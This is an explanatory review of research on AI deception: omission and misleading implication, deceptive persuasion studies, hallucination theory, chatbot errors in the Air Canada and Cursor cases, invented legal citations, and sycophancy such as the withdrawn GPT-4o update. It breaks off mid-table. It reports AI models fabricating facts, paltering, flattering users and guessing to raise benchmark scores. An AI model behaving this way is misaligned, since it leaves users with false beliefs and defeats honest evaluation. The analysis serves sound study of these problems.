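As an example of omission, suppose a user writes, "I'm taking this for my anxiety because it's clinically proven. Should I have it with food?" The assistant correctly says yes and stops there. Nothing it said is false, but the user still wrongly believes that the treatment is clinically proven, and the assistant could easily have corrected this. Calling this an omission requires a standard for what a good answer would include. If the user had asked only about food, it would be much harder to say that the answer should have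 mentioned the clinical evidence.

The assistant could mislead by implication if it wrote, "Researchers have tested this supplement in several clinical trials, and many people who take it say they feel calmer." Both halves could be true, but the user will probably assume that the assistant mentions the trials because they had good results. A fact-checker would pass the sentence. To find the problem, someone would have to show the sentence to readers and ask them what the trials found.

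The boundary between omission and misleading implication is unclear. The sentence "A clinical trial found that this supplement reduced anxiety" leaves out two trials, which sounds like omission, and uses a true statement to suggest something false, which sounds like misleading implication. Shi and colleagues define omission as failing to provide relevant true information, and their definition of pragmatic distortion includes selective emphasis, so both definitions apply. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2015) avoids the overlap by defining half-truths separately from withholding information.

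Chisholm and Feehan's distinction suggests a simpler rule. A case is misleading implication if the assistant's words led the user to the false belief, and omission if the belief came from somewhere else and the answer failed to correct it. Under this rule, the sentence about a single trial is a misleading implication and the answer about food is an omission. Coders can usually apply the rule to a transcript if the user's earlier messages show what the user already believed.

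A coder can't identify the cause from the transcript in the same way, because any of the three answers could be a plausible continuation, an attempt to please, or a means to some objective. Shi and colleagues accept this, and distinguish behavioural from strategic deception by the best-supported explanation of an output rather than by the output itself. Finding that explanation takes other evidence, such as whether the model's answers change when misleading someone would serve its objective. A coder with only one transcript should therefore record the mechanism and object and leave the purpose blank.

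### What fifty benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks and found that 42% concern claims about the world. Only three concern sources, although studies have found that models fabricate from 6% to over 90% of their citations. Users are the audience in 76% of the benchmarks, evaluators in 16%, and developers or training processes in 6%.

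The imbalance between mechanisms is even greater. According to Shi and colleagues, every benchmark tests fabrication, 18% test omission, and only three touch on misleading implication. Their own list of codes gives slightly different totals, with 49 benchmarks marked for fabrication (AbstentionBench is marked for omission alone) and ten, or 20%, marked for omission, but the overall pattern is the same.

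The benchmarks on the list also cover omission less well than the percentage suggests, because none of the ten would detect an ordinary assistant that answers the question about food and leaves out the failed trials. Eight concern strategic deception, such as agents that hide information in a negotiation. The other two concern how models report their own uncertainty. One of these, AbstentionBench, uses 20 datasets to test whether a model declines to answer when a question has no known answer, rests on a false premise or lacks necessary details. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average.

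The three benchmarks that touch on misleading implication also approach it indirectly, and Shi and colleagues say that none makes it the main subject. WOLF has models play a hidden-role game based on Werewolf, and one of its categories is misdirection. PersuSafety tests whether models use unethical persuasion strategies. ELEPHANT measures a social form of sycophancy, in which a model supports whichever side of a moral conflict the user takes.

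Fabrication is easier to score because a benchmark can compare an answer with a reference. To score omission, its designers must decide in advance what a good answer would include, and to score misleading implication they must know what readers would infer. Shi and colleagues suggest adding parallel versions to existing factual benchmarks to check whether a model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly. For the supplement, a benchmark could list the three trials as required content and then ask a panel of people who read the answer whether the supplement works.

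Developers who train and select models mainly on tests of fabrication may get models that say fewer false things but still leave users with false beliefs. Shi and colleagues warn that a system with a reason to mislead might favour true but misleading statements, because these are the hardest to detect and penalise. Even without such a reason, training could reward a vague, favourable sentence about the supplement over a blunt statement that two trials had failed, because the vague sentence would pass a fact-check and please the user. This is a plausible prediction, not a finding, because there are hardly any benchmarks that could test it.

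### Which kinds of deception change opinions

The mechanisms may also differ in how strongly they affect people. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classified deceptive arguments written by AI and tested each kind on readers.

The researchers began with an Anthropic dataset in which five Claude models had written arguments about social issues with permission to deceive. They had five models from each of the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families do the same. Each model wrote three arguments for each of 56 claims, for a total of 840 arguments per family and 3,360 overall.

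Two people and three language models labelled the main deceptive pattern in each of a model family's arguments. No model labelled arguments from its own family, because it might have treated patterns particular to its own output as general ones. Experts then merged similar labels into 79 candidate strategies. Five experts removed any that weren't both persuasive and deceptive, judging deception by McCornack's theory, and merged the rest into eight.

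| Strategy | How it works | Mechanism assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects only some of the real data | Fabrication |
| Authority misuse | Invents endorsements or quotes experts out of context | Fabrication |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and demands that opponents disprove it | Omission |
| Appeal to social norms | Relies on majority opinion or tradition | Omission |
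| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises don't support | Misleading implication |
| Topic manipulation | Changes the subject or attacks the opponents | Misleading implication |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses fear, pity or hope in place of reasons | Misleading implication |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors | Misleading implication |

Several of these assignments are debatable. Uncertainty exploitation makes a claim ambiguous, which sounds more like equivocation than concealment. An appeal to social norms may not deceive anyone. The researchers' example is the claim that most developed countries already register drones. If that is true, the argument may be weak, but it isn't obvious what false belief it causes.

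The experts' agreement was fairly high at each stage, from 0.76 to 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance. But when the experts merged the labels, they could count two differently worded labels as agreement if they decided after discussion that both meant the same thing. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their figures describe reliability within their own procedure. It is still unclear whether new coders could tell the eight strategies apart in new texts.

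The researchers divided 602 people into ten groups of about 60. Eight groups read arguments that each used a single strategy, one read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read arguments that used only facts. Everyone rated their opinion from 1 to 7 on ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and space tourism. After each rating, they read an argument of 250 to 300 words written by Claude Sonnet 4 and rated their opinion again. Five of the arguments supported the reader's first opinion and five opposed it.

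Yeo and colleagues measured the result with a persuasion success index:

PSI = S × D × (A₂ − A₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the reader's agreement with the claim before and after the argument. S is 1 if the reader first agreed with the claim and −1 if they disagreed. D is 1 if the argument supported the reader's view and −1 if it opposed it. Suppose a reader rates their agreement with the sale of lab-grown meat at 2, reads an argument in favour, and then rates it at 4. The index is (−1) × (−1) × (4 − 2) = 2. Any value above zero counts as a success, so a move from 2 to 3 would count even though the reader still disagrees with the claim.

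Four strategies succeeded significantly more often when they opposed the reader:

| Strategy | Success when the argument agreed with the reader | Success when it opposed the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | 27.3% | 39.0% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that deception is most powerful when it contradicts what people believe, but the scale probably explains part of the gap. A reader who starts at 6 can move only one point further in favour but five points against. Also, anyone whose second answer is more moderate, for whatever reason, counts as a success for an opposing argument and a failure for an agreeing one.

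Comparing each strategy with the factual control group avoids this problem, because both groups read opposing arguments and used the same scale. Only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed opinions significantly more than factual arguments did. Invented endorsements from Nobel laureates, appeals to fear and loaded language had no clear advantage over factual arguments. The combination of three strategies did not do better than the strongest single strategy.

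The winning category, information manipulation, includes both inventing facts and selecting real ones, so the 69.7% can't show whether fabrication persuades people better than misleading implication does. Splitting the category in two would have answered this. The difference matters to developers because fact-checking would stop an invented World Health Organization statistic but not a real one chosen to mislead.

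The study also used only 20 texts for each strategy, one for each side of each topic. Its statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between texts, so a few unusually good arguments could have produced some of the advantage.

### Changed opinions and false beliefs

This experiment measured agreement with claims such as "Gas car sales should be banned after a set phase-out date". Readers can change their opinion on such a claim without acquiring a false belief. Those who came to support the ban may have believed an invented statistic, or may have ignored it and found the general point reasonable.

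Interviews with ten more participants suggest that some people doubt a statistic but still accept that the point behind it could be right. One participant strongly opposed the ban at first, rating it 6 on a scale where 4 was neutral. The argument cited fabricated research to claim that electric vehicles would cut emissions of toxic pollutants by over 90%. The participant doubted the numbers but thought the point could be right, and moved to a 4. Another called a statistic "too absurdly high" but still found the overall situation possible. Yeo and colleagues treat such cases as deception that works despite doubts about the details. On the definition used here, these participants were deceived only if they came away believing something false, such as that the benefit was larger than it is. A factual question after each argument would have shown whether they did.

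Yeo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues that comes closer to measuring deception, because it tested belief in false news. An AI chatbot that gave deceptive explanations of whether news was true made people believe misinformation more strongly than they did without AI, and the deceptive explanations had more effect than truthful ones.

Readers who said they knew little about a topic changed their views more when an argument opposed them, especially under the two strongest strategies. People who scored low on a short test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer also changed their views more. General trust in AI had no significant overall effect. These results fit the idea that people resist a false argument mainly by comparing it with other things they know. That would also make assistants risky on topics people know little about, which is where they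 most want to use them.

The experiment is a better guide to AI-written propaganda than to everyday answers. The researchers told the model which deceptive strategy to use, as a campaigner might, and the participants were the audience. The results therefore can't show how often an assistant would mislead its own user without such an instruction. Participants also saw one message per topic and couldn't reply, though some wanted to ask about the evidence on the other side. In a conversation, they could have challenged a false statistic, but the model could also have invented a defence of it, so the effect could have been smaller or larger.

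In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues asked models to persuade people in conversation, without assigning them a deceptive strategy. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompting methods up to 27%. These methods worked largely by getting the models to use more information, and where they increased persuasion they also tended to reduce accuracy.

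This has at least two possible explanations. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of true ones and start making up plausible ones. The false claims would then be a by-product, like the arthritis claim, and might add nothing to the persuasion. Alternatively, training for persuasion may have favoured convincing falsehoods because they changed more minds. That would be close to strategic deception, because training would have reinforced these outputs for their misleading effect. Researchers could test these explanations by correcting only the false claims in a set of conversations and checking whether the corrected versions persuade new readers equally well.

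## Invented facts with no one intending to deceive

Language models also make false claims when nobody has asked them to persuade anyone. A customer asks about a refund, or a lawyer asks for a precedent, and the assistant describes a rule or a case that doesn't exist. Such hallucinations don't clearly fit classifications that assume someone intends to deceive.

### How training produces plausible errors

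In May 2025, Adam Kalai and fellow researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors follow from ordinary statistics. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

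They compare writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that writes can also judge, if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If these judgements are often wrong, the model must often write false statements too:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model will be wrong about half the time when it judges whether a date is correct. This means it will be wrong nearly every time it writes a date, unless it declines to answer.

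To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about 20% of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some allowances, which lower the minimum to about 18% with 100 million training statements and δ at zero.

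This holds even if every statement in the training text is true. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly, because people who write about a birthday usually know the date.

Some false answers have other causes. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3. It processes the word in chunks such as "EEP", not letter by letter. A related model that first spelled the word out gave the correct answer, 1. Models can also repeat false claims found in their training text, such as the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. An earlier version of Kalai's theory would not count that claim as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the earlier version has no notion of truth and treats anything the source documents can contain as a fact.

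That separates repeated misconceptions from invented details more clearly than Park and colleagues' word "systematic" does. Someone could in principle search the training text for the claim, but outsiders can rarely see that text.

### Why models guess when they could admit doubt

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score their models often prevents this. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and each has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer to any of the other 40. On those 40, one model always guesses, while the other says "I don't know".

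| | Guesses | Admits doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 60 |
| False answers | 30 | 0 |
| Score at 1 point per correct answer | 70 | 60 |
| Score with 3 points off per false answer | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that produced 30 falsehoods ranks first. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

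They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The last row of the table uses a threshold of 75%, so the formula gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, apparently by mistake.) They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not be enough, because a cautious model would still score lower than one that guesses on all the other tests.

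The mathematical argument that guessing raises benchmark scores is hard to dispute. It is less certain that these scores are the main reason hallucinations persist, because that claim rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment comparing models developed under the two scoring rules. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing.

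This kind of scoring gives no credit for a wrong guess, however convincing it sounds, so false statements are a by-product of trying to answer correctly, not a result of rewarding deception. Human raters, however, can reward a convincing error.

### A refund and a login rule

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's false answer involves Air Canada, whose chatbot may not have used a language model. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy excluded claims after travel.

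In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which does not require an intent to deceive. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was negligent in making the statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

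Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

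Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A person may have written the wrong answer years before, which would make it an outdated or careless script rather than a hallucination. Either way, the answer was misleading output, and its origin made no legal difference.

A clearer case occurred in April 2025 at the company that makes the coding tool Cursor. Some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI bot replied that this was expected under a policy limiting each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Some users had already announced that they were cancelling when co-founder Michael Truell publicly acknowledged that the reply came from a bot.

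The invented policy was convincing because it explained logouts that users could see for themselves. Users were wrong about why they were logged out and about whether the company had decided to restrict them. The false statement also hurt the company that deployed the bot, so the case clearly does not meet the military requirement that a deceiver gain something.

### Invented precedents

Court citations, like birthdays, follow a predictable format, but their details may appear in very few documents. A model can therefore easily produce a plausible case name, court and year for a decision that no court ever made.

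Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions on this problem. It listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company.

These figures count decisions, so they leave out false citations that nobody noticed or that a court did not mention. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, though it also includes some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The tenfold rise therefore does not measure the change in the models' error rate, since more lawyers may be using AI and more judges and opponents may be checking for its mistakes.

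Specialised tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems that fetch documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

A lawyer who files a citation to a case that an AI model invented, believing the case is real, has misled the court without lying about the case. But a filing carries the lawyer's name, which implies that the lawyer has read the cases it cites, and a judge is entitled to assume so. A lawyer who hasn't read them knows that this implication is false.

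### Errors in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the largest study of assistants' answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user. Including minor issues, the figure was 81%.

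Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The headline figure of 45% therefore does not mean that almost half the answers contained invented facts.

Two features of the study may have affected the ratings. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers, and each question asked the assistant to use that organisation's sources where possible. Few ordinary users would add this request, which gave the assistants an extra way to fail.

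One answer from Gemini contained several kinds of error. Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as serious evidence. It also altered the quotation and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The joke was no longer labelled as satire, as can happen when people forward satirical clips, but here nobody had forwarded it.

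The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. One would expect this drop if scoring rewards guessing, although users also want fewer refusals when the answers are right. Accuracy improved over the same period. Among answers the BBC itself rated, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) that a Polish research organisation repeated the study and got similar results.

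The closest thing to a newer successor is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026 by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a news report by the Turkish outlet TRT Haber. But on 15 September DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England had last won a major football trophy in 2025, but on other days said 2022.

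Some of these errors have traceable causes. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its answer wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August. The source was genuine and the subtraction was correct, so "invented fact" is a poor description. The user still received a wrong number, and the answer's tone gave no reason to doubt it.

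### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers think "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination". Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit* as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but a bullshitter doesn't, and may say something true by luck. Frankfurt later added that bullshitters pretend to be conveying information when they are mainly trying to influence what their audience thinks.

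In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "bullshit" fits language models better than "lying" or "hallucination". Lying requires a speaker who believes the statement is false. "Hallucination" suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, but the same process produces its true and false sentences. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifferent to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They think language models produce at least the soft kind.

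One objection is that indifference is an attitude, and a model may not have attitudes. A stopped clock has no concern for the truth either, but nobody would call its output bullshit. If a lack of concern were enough for soft bullshit, the clock would qualify, and the term would add little to "unreliable". The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu avoid this problem by defining the bullshit of language models through their designers' intent, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

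The opposite objection is that models may represent the truth too well for the label to fit. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was accurate. OpenAI also found that GPT-4, before the later stages of training, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right. A system like this contains usable information about its own likely errors, whether or not one calls that a belief. It would be indifferent to the truth only if its statements failed to reflect that information, which researchers can test.

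### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement being true and whether the model asserts or denies it. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it lies about all four, denying the first two and asserting the others, r is -0.99 and the index is still 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index therefore distinguishes indifference from lying and from honest mistakes, in which a model asserts something false to which it gave a high probability.

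Liang and colleagues used it to study the effect of training on human ratings. In their simulated shop, an assistant helped a customer find a product with a certain feature, such as 5G. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked it, or left this open. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

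| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The model's claims changed much more than the probabilities the researchers took as its beliefs, so they conclude that it had become less committed to reporting what its information indicated, rather than confused about the products.

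"Indifference" seems the wrong word for this result, though. An indifferent assistant would make mistakes in both directions, but this one nearly always erred in favour of the product. The index can't distinguish the two patterns, because always answering "yes" weakens the correlation much as answering at random does. The assistant's false claims presumably got high ratings because customers believed them. That fits functional deception and comes close to strategic deception, even though the researchers never instructed the model to mislead.

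The evidence has limits. Liang and colleagues inferred the model's "belief" from the probability of its first token in answer to a multiple-choice question, which is itself an output. The models were also small, and the training rewarded customer satisfaction before customers could discover a mistake. Commercial developers use a wider mix of signals, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human ratings reduced hallucinations and common misconceptions. These findings are compatible if the effect of such training depends on whether the raters can recognise an error.

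### Four forms of bullshit

Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of misleading language. Training on ratings increased all four in the shop. It also increased them, but by much less, in BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistant roles.

| Form | Meaning | Increase in the shop | Increase in BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% |
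| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% |
| Paltering | Partial truths that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% |

Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers estimated how much each form reduced the value customers got from their purchases, holding the others constant. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims did about equal damage. Afterwards, the damage from paltering had nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the damage from unverified claims had hardly changed. Paltering was now the most harmful form, and a test that checks only for false sentences would have missed it.

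However, the people who labelled the answers with the four forms agreed little with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance. Liang and colleagues used a language model for most of the labelling, and it matched the majority of the human raters in 70% to 90% of cases. That majority is a weak standard because the raters mostly disagreed. The three mechanisms of fabrication, omission and misleading implication are easier to apply. Of the four forms, only empty rhetoric does not clearly fit one of these mechanisms, and it may not cause a false belief at all.

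### Whether the firm is the deceiver

Even if the model has no intentions, the firm that offers it does. No one at Air Canada seems to have wanted passengers like Moffatt, who relied on its chatbot, to believe that they could claim the discount after flying. But by putting the chatbot on its website to answer questions, the airline did invite them to believe that it was a reliable source for the airline's rules.

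A company can deceive people about an assistant's reliability without deceiving them about any particular fact. Suppose a company's own tests show that one answer in ten is false, and it advertises the assistant as dependable. It can't know which customers will get the false answers, but it knows that the general claim is untrue. If customers believe that claim, the company has deceived them under the traditional definition. If it had never tested the assistant, it would be better described as negligent.

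An assistant's tone can also create this belief, as advertising can. Chris Morris, the head of Full Fact, said that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and nearly half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Some of this trust may come from good experiences with assistants, so it doesn't prove that firms misled anyone. Still, a developer that knows how often its assistant is wrong, but keeps it sounding equally certain every time, is responsible for part of the impression.

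A small warning that the assistant can make mistakes only partly corrects this, because it applies equally to every answer. A grieving passenger can't tell from it whether the 90-day rule is one of the mistakes. An answer like "I'm not sure, please check the fare rules before you book" would have been more useful, but that kind of answer earns no points on most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined.

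## Flattery and the appearance of a person

The passenger who relied on Air Canada's chatbot did nothing to make its answer wrong, but users contribute more to their own false beliefs when an assistant flatters them or seems to care about them. They tell it one side of a quarrel and reward it for agreeing, or they read feelings into generated text. Whaley left self-deception out of his theory of deception, so the military classifications offer little help with beliefs that people partly create for themselves.

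### How approval produces agreement

Sycophancy probably owes much to training on human ratings, because raters may slightly prefer answers that side with them.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in datasets of rated answers. Among answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers also more often gave vague suggestions instead of clear guidance (58% compared with 54%). In 10,000 pairs of answers from another dataset, the gaps were in the same direction, at one and six percentage points.

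These differences are small, and a warm answer may also be better in other ways. But training applies the same preference repeatedly, so even a slight one can change how an assistant usually answers. Ratings can't explain why assistants accept the user's assumptions so often, though, because raters showed no significant preference for answers that did. Assistants may have learned this in the first stage of training, since people who reply to a question usually accept its premises.

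### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). The main problem was the weight that training gave to users' "thumbs up" clicks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In its longer account, OpenAI said that a new reward based on these clicks had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly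 off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, without figures that outsiders could check. But it fits the evidence from Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where training an assistant for immediate satisfaction made it claim that products had features they lacked. A ChatGPT user clicks "thumbs up" right after reading the advice, usually before acting on it. Asking users whether they liked the new model couldn't reveal the problem either, because their approval had caused it.

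The update fits the definition of functional deception to the extent that its flattery regularly left people with false beliefs, because the training rewarded approval rather than truth. Calling it strategic deception would require evidence that training selected the flattering answers because users believed them, since people can also enjoy praise they don't quite believe. The FTC's proposed policy on accuracy would be awkward to apply here, because OpenAI deliberately chose the new reward but not the flattery.

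### Measuring flattery without a right answer

Researchers first measured sycophancy with factual claims. A user says, "I think Nice is the capital of France", and the researchers check whether the assistant agrees. This test doesn't work when a user asks whether they treated a friend badly.

Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark around the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might threaten it. Cheng and colleagues call doing either too much "social sycophancy". It can occur even when the assistant contradicts the user. If someone writes, "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what was right for you" flatters them by disagreeing.

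For three forms of social sycophancy, the score is the average difference between the model and people who answered the same prompts:

S = (1/n) × Σ (model's answer − human answer)

Each answer counts as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of prompts. The table gives the results for 3,027 requests for advice, averaged over 11 models.

| Form | What the answer does | Humans | Models | Score |
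|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassures users about their feelings or views | 22% | 72% | 0.50 |
| Indirectness | Hedges or makes vague suggestions | 21% | 84% | 0.63 |
| Framing | Accepts the assumptions in the question | 60% | 88% | 0.28 |

The researchers ran these tests between March and September 2025 on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so current models may score differently. The human answers are also a debatable standard, because strangers on the internet can be blunt and some of the models' validation may just be politeness.

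The fourth form, moral sycophancy, can be measured without a human standard. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the writer, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the models they tested cleared the narrator in both versions in 48% of cases, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for a small Llama model.

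General leniency could explain part of this. A model that cleared 70% of narrators, whatever they had done, would clear both sides in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. Perhaps neither person behaved badly, or the rewriting made the second narrator more sympathetic. The cause may not matter much to users, because two people who have quarrelled could each come away with the assistant's support.

Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. This was a five-week student project, and a result from one model can't show that reasoning reduces sycophancy in general. Sycophancy may also depend on how people reach a model. Researchers usually test through an API, a connection that lets one program call another, whereas most users type into an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access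 modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two using ELEPHANT's prompts and reports different rates of social sycophancy, so a score from an API may not describe what app users see.

Results also depend on what a benchmark counts. DarkBench, published in 2025 by Esben Kran and colleagues, tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour and detected sycophancy in only 13% of cases. Cheng and colleagues point out that a Claude model and a Mistral model had low rates of explicit agreement on DarkBench, while similar models from the same companies had high rates of social sycophancy. An assistant can correct a user's mistake about geography and still tell the user that a quarrel was someone else's fault.

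### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect on users. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases where Reddit readers agreed that the writer was in the wrong. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home from such a park. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

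The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the gaps for the three sets of prompts were 48, 51 and 47 points. In the ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the writer 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher, so the models affirmed the writer more than twice as often.

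The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit readers had blamed them, then read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

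| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
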